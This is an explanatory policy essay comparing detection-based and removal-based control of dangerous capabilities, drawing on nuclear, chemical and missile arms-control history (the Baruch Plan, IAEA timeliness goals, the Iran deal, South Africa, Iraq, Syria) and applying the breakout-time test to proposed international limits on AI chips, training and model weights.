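# Detection or Removal: Two Ways to Control Dangerous Technological Capabilities

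## What are detection-based and removal-based control?

Detection-based control and removal-based control are two ways to prevent harm from a dangerous technology. Detection-based control leaves the capability, or its ingredients, in place and relies on monitoring to detect misuse and on a response to stop it. Removal-based control destroys or dismantles the capability or the means of producing it, or prevents anyone from creating them. Both have a long record in nuclear, chemical and missile arms control, and researchers have more recently proposed both for artificial intelligence (AI).

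Reprocessing plants, for example, extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can then go into new fuel or into a bomb. Under detection-based control, a government keeps such a plant running and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure what goes in and out, seal the containers and install cameras. Under removal-based control, the government dismantles the plant or never builds it, so the plutonium stays in the used fuel and anyone who later wants a bomb has to build a plant first.

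Hardly any real regime is purely one or the other. IAEA inspectors can stop tracking a batch of nuclear material once its owner has used it up or diluted it beyond use, so removal brings the watching to an end. American law makes a judgement about warning part of a decision about removal. Since 1978 the section of the U.S. Code headed *Subsequent arrangements* has told the Secretary of Energy what to weigh before approving the reprocessing of American-supplied fuel at a plant new to such work. The foremost consideration is whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion. If the warning would come too late, that counts heavily against letting anyone extract the plutonium. (The rule has had less bite than its wording suggests. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, argues that the executive branch undid it by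 granting some trading partners long-term consent in advance.)

Proposals for AI also combine detection and removal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a regime that gathers AI chips into monitored sites. Inspectors who find a hidden stock of chips either bring it under monitoring or dismantle it. If monitoring cannot determine what a chip is doing, they switch it off and keep checking that it stays off.

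### What there is to watch or remove

A nuclear weapons programme needs material, plants and expertise, and a successful one also has finished weapons. Material is the easiest of these to measure. The IAEA plans inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Expertise cannot be measured this way, and it remains after everything else is dismantled. This is why reconstitution, the rebuilding of a capability after its removal, is a constant concern.

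The AI models discussed here are essentially very large sets of numbers, called weights, which determine the output for a given input. In training, developers run enormous amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Developers can also train a finished model further to change its behaviour, usually at a much lower cost than the original training.

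All of this takes compute, which Gan (2026) defines in *Agreements Have a Clock* as the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI laboratory runs. Gan also points out that research and customer service use the same chips. A data centre that answers customers' requests today could therefore train a new model next month, and an inspector who only counts chips will not notice the change.

A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall these open-weight models or monitor all their uses.

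Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, catalogued the points at which governments could step in, from chip shipments to the movements of individual researchers. Set beside the nuclear list, the main options look like this:

| Ingredient | Ways to watch it | Ways to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Measure it, seal the containers | Dilute it or ship it abroad |
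| Nuclear plants | Check designs, install cameras, visit | Dismantle them |
| Finished weapons | Count them, inspect their bases | Destroy them |
| Weapons expertise | Keep track of specialists | None directly; specialists can move to other work |
| AI chips | Track shipments, inspect data centres | Destroy them or switch them off |
| Chip factories | Satellite images, on-site inspection | Shut them down |
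| Training runs | Monitor what the chips are doing | Take away the compute they need |
| Model weights | Check security, log access | Delete every copy, while the copies are still few |
| Knowledge inside a model | Test the model for dangerous abilities | Keep it out of the training data, or alter the weights |

Like nuclear plants, chips and chip factories are physical, expensive and hard to hide in large numbers. Weights are closer to expertise, but copying them takes minutes and requires no teacher. The stage of development also matters. Barnett and colleagues observe that once developers have trained a dangerous system, limits on training are less relevant to it and control has to shift to inference.

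Their catalogue also grades how ready each measure was in mid-2025. They saw no technical hurdle to tracking chip shipments, or to shutting a factory and confirming the shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. Chips that report their own location got the lowest grade, which is for measures without a working prototype. They call the grades preliminary, but both the detection measures and the removal measures include easy and hard ones.

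### From breach to response

Leaving an ingredient in place is tolerable only if somebody can act before the harm is complete. Suppose a country has agreed not to train models above a certain size and then secretly begins to do so. The breach begins when the prohibited work starts, whether or not anyone has noticed. Some time later a signal appears, perhaps a satellite photograph of heavy cooling equipment on a building missing from the register. Officials must then confirm what the signal means, governments must decide how to respond, and the response must take effect.

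Confirmation is slow partly because many signals turn out to be innocent. Gottemoeller (2010) told the US Senate that most compliance issues under START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, reflected differing interpretations of its complex inspection rules. The Arms Control Association, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, therefore wants verification regimes to include a procedure for consultation and clarification as well as the means to gather evidence. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list ambiguous findings and attribution (establishing who was responsible) among the broader challenges for AI verification, though they think these may be manageable.

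The steps after confirmation have a worse reputation. Ifft, writing on nuclear arms control, calls effective response "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes" and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. Some work on AI leaves out response. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, say that their analysis ends at detection.

Three durations summarise the sequence. The detection delay, D, runs from the breach to a finding firm enough to act on, so it includes confirmation. The response delay, R, runs from that finding to a response that takes effect, so it includes the time governments spend deciding. Breakout time, B, runs from the breach to the dangerous capability itself; readers may know the term from the dispute over Iran's enrichment programme. Detection-based control can stop a violation only if

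$$D + R < B.$$

A response that arrives after B may still punish the violator, but it no longer prevents anything. The same condition can be written as D < B − R, where B − R is the response window, the latest point at which a finding is still useful.

Versions of this test are decades old. The U.S. Code calls for warning of a diversion "well in advance of" the time when a state could turn the material into a bomb, and Greenberg explains that Congress meant this to give the United States some chance to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has in the past called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) says that no agreement is completely verifiable and lists, among the questions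 to consider instead, whether timely remedies could reverse the damage. Gan applies the same test to a pause in AI development, replacing B with the time a rival needs to catch up.

The IAEA defines conversion time as how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 weeks for their compounds, 1 to 3 months for material still inside used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a planning rule under which detection time "should correspond approximately to" these conversion times. Read literally, this rule gets the test slightly wrong, because it sets D about equal to B and leaves R only the time needed for transport and final assembly, which the conversion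 times omit.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a country could reach a forbidden AI capability 12 months after a breach. Inspectors need 7 months to make a firm finding, and governments need 4 more to make a response effective. The total is 11 months, so detection succeeds with a month to spare.

Now suppose the country already owns a finished data centre full of suitable chips, so B falls to 6 months. The inspectors are as good and the governments as quick as before, but the response comes 5 months too late.

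There are three remedies: detect faster, respond faster, or lengthen B by removing something.

| Case (months) | B | D | R | D + R | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 1 to spare |
| B falls | 6 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 5 late |
| Faster detection | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 to spare |
| Instant response | 6 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 late |
| Chips removed, B restored | 12 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 1 to spare |

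Here a faster response is not enough by itself, because detection alone takes longer than the breakout. Faster detection would be enough, but D would have to drop from 7 months to under 2, which would be hard for inspectors to achieve. Removing the chips forces the country to obtain new ones before it can train anything, so the old monitoring is good enough again.

The time gained by removing a capability depends on how quickly a violator can replace it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. Those times are for companies building openly, and a secret project would probably take longer unless a smaller site was enough for its purpose. For nuclear weapons, the IAEA's figures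 imply that a state with plutonium metal is days from bomb components, while a state with plutonium only in used fuel is months away. Leaving a state with only used fuel therefore gives inspectors more time to detect a violation without requiring them to work faster.

Real cases are harder than the invented one for two reasons. First, B can shrink even while everybody complies, as it does in Gan's model because the stock of chips keeps growing. Second, the violator chooses how to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide verification into several subgoals and point out that a violator has to defeat only one of them to stay hidden. A rational violator will pick the subgoal where the chance of getting caught is lowest, so the regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly its chance on that subgoal. Averaging D over all the ways of cheating would therefore make the regime look more effective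 than it is.

### Deterring, interrupting and slowing

The inequality tests only whether a response can interrupt a violation already under way. Monitoring may also deter violations before they begin. Krass (1985), writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says verification has two basic purposes, to deter violations through "a credible threat of discovery" and to build confidence in a treaty. The IAEA also hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states, but admits that this effect is essentially impossible to quantify.

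Deterrence can work where interruption would fail, because a government may hold back if discovery is likely and the penalty would be severe, even if the penalty would come after B. Deterrence can also fail where interruption looks feasible, if the violator expects the other governments to delay. And it cannot deter a developer who crosses a forbidden line by accident, which is a real possibility in AI because developers do not always know in advance what a new model will be able to do.

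The physical delay from removing a plant or chips does not depend on anyone's expectations. A determined violator and a careless one both need time to replace what was removed, whether or not anybody is watching. That time is finite, however, and someone still has to notice the rebuilding.

Removal can make violations easier to detect. Inspectors at a working reprocessing plant must determine whether a few kilograms have gone missing from a large flow of material, whereas under a ban the plant's existence is a violation. Barnett and colleagues argue similarly for a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. Rival states would need to check only that nobody was making cutting-edge chips, which is easier than checking what each chip was being used for. The halt would not affect chips already in use, and the authors acknowledge that its effect depends on how soon it begins.

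## Why did nuclear planners doubt inspection alone?

The argument that a banned activity is easier to police than a permitted one goes back to the first detailed American plan for controlling nuclear weapons. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, took charge of a committee that gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was their technical expert. They set out their conclusions that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

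The consultants started with the obvious scheme, in which nations would keep their own nuclear industries, admit inspectors and promise not to build bombs. They had expected to make it work but unanimously rejected it. Uranium for power reactors passes through much the same mines and plants as uranium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what an owner intended to do with a lawful product.

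They also thought the job nearly impossible to staff. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which separates the bomb-usable isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that good engineers would want such work and compared the likely recruits to the men who joined Prohibition squads. A force that did only police work would also fall behind technically, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory whose operating principle they had never heard of.

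The consultants' main objection was political. If rival nations all own plants they could convert to bomb-making, each will suspect the others, and that suspicion gives each a reason to start a secret programme. Better instruments would not solve this problem. The consultants still called inspection a vital component of any system, and they looked for a way to limit the task to what inspectors could manage.

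### Taking the dangerous work out of national hands

The planners proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous activity and leave the rest to nations and companies. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into useful amounts of plutonium or uranium-235, or making the weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though mining is only an early step toward a bomb. Enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235), plutonium-producing reactors and research on explosives also counted.

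Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely. Nations could also run small research reactors. With some supervision, they could run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with another isotope that makes it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants thought a state that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

This division changes what inspectors look for. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation as soon as it opens, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". They admitted that a determined government could hide a single site, but thought it could not hide the whole chain of work from mine to bomb. For suspicious sites outside the Authority's reach, they suggested that the Authority might ask an international court to request access.

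Nations could still seize the plants on their own soil. The consultants did not think guards could stop this, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized its plants, the others would still have theirs. They estimated that a state would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough bombs to matter in a war. Everyone would notice a seizure at once, so D is close to zero and almost the whole year is left for R. However, the state could make its first bomb sooner.

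Denaturing proved a weaker support than readers first assumed. Twelve Manhattan Project scientists, Oppenheimer among them, issued a clarification in April about the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Building a plant to remove the denaturant and using it to process enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, they wrote, but a state that already had such a plant would need only some months. Nobody should count on a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. The delay gained by removing usable material thus depended on detecting hidden plants. (Today the IAEA gives almost no credit for denatured plutonium: it applies the same 8-kilogram threshold to nearly all isotopic mixtures.)

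### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to take the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but added enforcement, with "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946.

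The two sides disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Under Baruch's terms, the United States would eliminate its bombs only once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and then holding talks about checking the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

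Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's archive, reports that he began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, after an adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. But Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and did not expect Truman to give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, because the two powers wanted incompatible things and already distrusted each other.

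The plan failed over the transition, the years when one side would still have bombs and the other would have to open its territory, so nobody ever tested the consultants' reasoning about warning time. The consultants had foreseen this problem but left it to the negotiators, because they thought the order of the steps affected whether nations would accept the plan but not whether it would work.

### How the IAEA sets its inspection goals

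The IAEA, founded in 1957, adopted the approach the consultants had rejected, in which states own their plants, including enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the agency inspects them. Since inspectors cannot treat the existence of a plant as a warning, they have to detect missing material in time.

The agency uses the conversion time for a significant quantity to set a target detection time, which becomes the "timeliness goal" for each class of material. If someone diverts material the day after an inspection, the loss could go unnoticed until the next one, so the interval between inspections sets the longest likely delay in detection. To meet a one-month goal, inspectors have to verify the material about once a month, with seals and cameras covering the time in between.

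The goals in the safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) look like this beside the conversion times:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
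| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 in low-enriched form, or 10 tonnes natural | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Each detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time in its row. A state with plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the goal requires detection, and none of the goals guarantees any time for a response.

The agency can reply that its conversion times describe a worst case. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they assume a state that has already built the secret workshops, rehearsed with dummy components and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Few states are that well prepared, and the others would take longer. The agency also accepts longer detection times where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. This is reasonable for most countries, but it leaves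 little margin in a country that has made these preparations, where timely detection matters most.

### The 2015 Iran deal

The Iran deal of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, lengthened breakout time and tightened inspection together. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from sanctions, it agreed to these main changes:

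| | Before | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, for 10 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, for 15 years |
| Arak reactor | Nearly finished, able to make plutonium for one or two bombs a year | Core removed and filled with concrete, reactor to be redesigned |
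| Official US breakout estimate | 2–3 months | At least 12 months |

Centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate uranium-235, and the weights are for this gas. "Breakout" in the official estimates meant the time to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. These estimates are shorter than B as defined earlier because they leave out the time to build the bomb.

A rough calculation shows where the year came from. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

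$$\text{work} = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in them. One bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent. Making that from natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent left in the waste, takes about 5,400 separative work units. A cheat who started with the permitted 300 kilograms would need roughly 4,400, a saving of about 950. One who had a large stock of low-enriched uranium and left more uranium-235 in the waste would need only about 1,300.

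Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, does perhaps 0.9 units a year, and Iran was running about 9,000 of them before the deal. That gives four cases:

| Approximate time to one bomb's worth | 9,000 machines | 5,060 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Large uranium stock | 2 months | 3½ months |
| 300 kg cap | 6½ months | 12 months |

These figures ignore the time needed to rearrange the machines, which probably explains why the official estimate before the deal was a little longer. They also show that neither cut would have been enough by itself. Removing centrifuges alone would have gained about six weeks, because Iran had already done most of the work in producing its enriched uranium. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of that uranium to Russia in December 2015.

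The calculation covers only the machines that inspectors knew about. A hidden plant would have needed its own centrifuges and uranium, so the deal also let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, for 20 years, and the supply of uranium ore concentrate, for 25. To cheat in secret, Iran would have had to duplicate the whole supply chain. Inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Disputes over suspicious sites could take up to 24 days to resolve, which would still leave more than eleven months of the official year for a response.

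The removal was less thorough than it appears in the table. Iran was allowed to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them. It also kept its engineers and some research on better machines. Restarting the programme would therefore be much quicker than building it the first time.

### From withdrawal to war

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them openly. In November 2019 it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. The deal had left over a thousand centrifuges installed there but barred Iran from using them on uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

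Starting from uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the same formula gives only about 60 separative work units for a bomb's worth, if the waste still contains 20 per cent. The 5,060 centrifuges that the deal had allowed would do this work in about five days. Official estimates of the time needed also fell. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could produce the uranium for one bomb in under two weeks and would need several more months to make a weapon. By May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that producing the uranium would probably take less than one week.

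By then, Iran could have made its material in much less time than the IAEA's one-month goal. But The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes near-daily inspections of Iranian facilities before June 2025. Those visits made quick detection likely at declared sites, but there would have been only days to respond before the material was ready. The months Milley mentioned would have allowed more time to respond only if somebody could find the material after it left the plant.

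Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attack, and inspectors were due there on the day Israel struck. They never arrived, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that it had withdrawn its inspectors by late June because of the danger, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. UN sanctions returned that September, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. Its heaviest fighting eased in April without an agreement.

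As of mid-November 2026, the IAEA cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is. The last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The agency also cannot say where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that a deputy foreign minister has since said inspectors will not see the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

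### What went wrong

Defenders of the Iran nuclear deal blame its failure on the American withdrawal, and the record from 2016 to 2018 supports them. The cuts lengthened breakout time by about as much as the arithmetic predicts, and inspectors found Iran within the main limits. Detection also worked after the withdrawal, because Iran announced most of its breaches and inspectors measured the results. D was therefore close to zero for six years, but no government found a response that stopped the enrichment until two of them used force. Fred Iklé had asked in 1961 what would happen after a violation was detected. In Iran's case, governments imposed sanctions and negotiated while the stockpile grew.

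Critics reply that the deal was never going to last, because one president could leave it and its limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years. They wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether. Their argument has some support, since the parts of the programme that Iran dismantled more completely stayed out of use longer. The centrifuges left in place at Fordow were back in use within months of the first breaches, while the Arak reactor, whose core was full of concrete, had still not started up when Israel bombed it in 2025. But Iran had refused for years to end enrichment, and a stricter demand might have produced no deal, leaving breakout time at two or three months in 2015.

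People also disagree about what the bombing achieved. Trump said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. If the uranium is buried or the centrifuges are gone, breakout may take longer than it did before the strikes. But nobody outside Iran can confirm this, and Iran may not need to rebuild the old plants. By the formula above, a single group of about 170 IR-1 centrifuges, which would fit in a small building, could enrich 49 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium into enough for a bomb in roughly five months. Newer machines would be faster. The strikes may have lengthened B, but they ended the inspections that kept D short. The lack of inspections is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, and Iran denies seeking a bomb.

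Iran's government says that inspection helped bring on the attacks. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and argues that it owes nobody full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. A recent American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work has added to the dispute, and Grossi has written to Tehran promising to protect confidential information. Whether or not the accusation is fair, inspectors need a government to show them where its material is, and Iran's government now treats that information as something its enemies could use to choose targets.

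## What happened when states dismantled weapons?

Under the Iran deal, Iran dismantled part of its nuclear programme and left the rest under inspection. Other states have destroyed entire arsenals, and four of these cases left enough evidence to compare what each state destroyed, who checked and what remained.

| Case | What the owners gave up | Who checked | How long it took | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
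| Chemical stockpiles | 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons, from eight states | International inspectors at the destruction plants | 1997 to 2023 | Chemical industry, expertise, undeclared and abandoned weapons |
| INF missiles | 2,692 American and Soviet missiles and their launchers | Each side watched the other | June 1988 to May 1991 | Nuclear warheads, missile industry |
| South Africa's bombs | Six bombs and parts of a seventh | The IAEA, afterwards | February 1990 to September 1991 for the uranium, 1993 for the rest | Bomb-grade uranium, expertise |
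| Iraq's programmes | Chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles, nuclear plants | UN inspectors, partly afterwards | Mostly 1991 to the mid-1990s | Expertise, and gaps in the evidence |

### Chemical weapons and missiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and gave most owners of chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, until 29 April 2007 according to IDSA (2023), a defence institute in New Delhi. The OPCW (2023), the treaty's inspectorate, confirmed that the United States destroyed the last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Russia and the United States had owned 95 per cent of the total, according to IDSA (2021).

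Chemical weapons take a long time to destroy because a leak can kill workers and neighbours, so the owners had to build special plants. The American effort took more than 30 years, according to the government broadcaster VOA. For a quarter of a century, removal depended on detection, because somebody had to guard and count the remaining weapons until the end. Malay Mail (2022) reports that OPCW inspectors monitored the American work around the clock.

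Missiles take less time to destroy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed three years to destroy them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, an official history of the American inspections, the United States declared 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. American crews burned the Pershing missiles and sawed up the cruise missiles. Soviet crews blew up most of their SS-20s and destroyed a small number by launching them. The Soviet Union eliminated its last launchers on 28 May 1991, days before the deadline.

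American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination, which took 129 teams. They also had to verify that each missile was what the Soviets claimed. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie writes that before the first SS-20 was destroyed in front of his inspectors, the Soviets opened both ends of its canister and his team took measurements. Inspections continued for ten years after the last missile was eliminated, until 31 May 2001, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001).

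Removing one component of a weapon helps only while the owner has no substitute for it. Before American crews burned the first Pershing missiles, they removed the nuclear warheads and guidance systems and stored them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Destroys 1st Nuclear Missiles*. Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, argues that eliminating the missiles but not the warheads made sense in 1987 because the two sides had few other ways to deliver a warhead quickly over the same distances. Sea- and air-launched missiles and drones later became substitutes, so the ban provided less safety even before the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it.

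### What Syria left out

An inspector can confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching it burn, but this does not show whether the owner declared all of its missiles. Syria, for example, probably did not declare all of its weapons.

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. International teams then shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Business Recorder reports that most of this was destroyed aboard an American ship, the MV Cape Ray. But UN and OPCW investigators found the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile had left the country. NDTV notes that the OPCW has blamed Syria for several attacks.

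Inspectors spent a decade asking about gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. By late 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues and settled seven. Some of the other 19 concerned potentially large amounts of undeclared agents and munitions.

President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that the OPCW suspected more than 100 sites were linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, several times as many as Assad had declared. These sites did not necessarily store weapons, and looters, bombs or the old government may have emptied many of them. Still, the July 2023 announcement covered only declared stockpiles, and Syria began opening the undeclared sites only after its government changed.

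### South Africa's bombs

South Africa built its bombs in secret and took them apart in secret. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the work on 26 February 1990. By 6 September 1991 technicians had melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force. De Klerk told parliament in March 1993. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) lists six finished devices and a seventh for which workers had made the uranium core and some other parts. (Some later accounts simply count seven.)

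The inspectors therefore had to confirm that South Africa had dismantled weapons they had never seen. South African officials had destroyed most of the classified documents in the week before the announcement, and nobody had kept notes on how the first device was dismantled. The uranium records were better. Inspectors examined thousands of operating records from the pilot enrichment plant, calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared this with the amount South Africa declared. They also audited every transfer of that uranium between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the arms company that made most of the bombs. The figures agreed, within the uncertainty normal for such records.

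The IAEA team also had to decide when a bomb part counted as destroyed. One criterion was that restoring the part could be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. The agency applied a similar rule to two test shafts in the Kalahari desert, which workers filled with sand and plugged with reinforced concrete. At best, dismantling under this rule forces a state to build from scratch, which experienced engineers will usually do faster the second time.

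Drawing on his work as the inspectors' weapons engineer, Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium metal, which it has used to make medical isotopes under inspection. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* estimates the current stock of highly enriched uranium at 100 to 1,000 kilograms and lists no enrichment plant. This stock is enough for several bombs, and a fully prepared state could turn the metal into bomb parts within days. Other governments accepted this arrangement because they trusted South Africa. They trusted Libya less when it gave up a failing nuclear programme in 2003, and the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride.

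Kelley reports that the IAEA understood the main facts within about six months. The weapons part took him roughly 30 person-days in the field. But the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

### Iraq after 1991

Iraq also destroyed weapons in secret, and governments argued about those weapons for twelve years. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and its longer-range missiles. A new commission, UNSCOM, ran the inspections, except for the nuclear part, which the IAEA handled. Some UNSCOM staff expected to need only 90 days.

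Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Inspectors soon found much more, and the UN teams destroyed what they found. UN News' *Iraq* lists missiles, launchers, chemical munitions, a chemical weapons complex and a germ warfare complex among the things destroyed. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, also includes 16 buildings used for nuclear weapons work.

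Meanwhile, Iraq had hidden part of its weapons stock from the inspectors, and in the summer of 1991 it destroyed most of what it had hidden without their supervision. When it later admitted this, it could not prove how much it had destroyed. For example, it claimed that 15 special missile warheads had arrived at Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them the next day. UNSCOM's aerial photographs from 9 July showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. Some of Iraq's other claims turned out to be true, so the inspectors could neither accept its account nor reject it.

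Britain's Iraq Inquiry records that UNSCOM could not account for about 16,000 empty munitions and 550 filled with mustard agent, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret. UNMOVIC (2005), the commission that replaced UNSCOM, concluded that Iraq had eliminated the physical evidence needed to fully verify its VX nerve agent program.

Iraq's earlier deception also gave inspectors good reason to doubt its statements, even when they were true. For four years it denied having a biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over documents it had been withholding. UNSCOM (1999) later said that it had to revise its earlier positive findings because most of them had taken Iraq's declarations at face value.

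The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. That June, Hans Blix (2003), the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of resumed weapons programmes, but that this did not necessarily mean there were none. The Iraq Survey Group, set up by the American government to search Iraq after the invasion, judged in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed producing chemical munitions, but recovered a small number of old munitions that had escaped destruction.

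So the removal had largely worked twelve years before anyone could confirm it. How far the secret destruction was to blame for the war is harder to judge. The inspectors reported real gaps in Iraq's chemical records, but Kelley says that Iraq cooperated extensively on nuclear matters in early 2003 and that the IAEA thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme existed. The invasion went ahead anyway, which suggests that better chemical records might not have prevented it.

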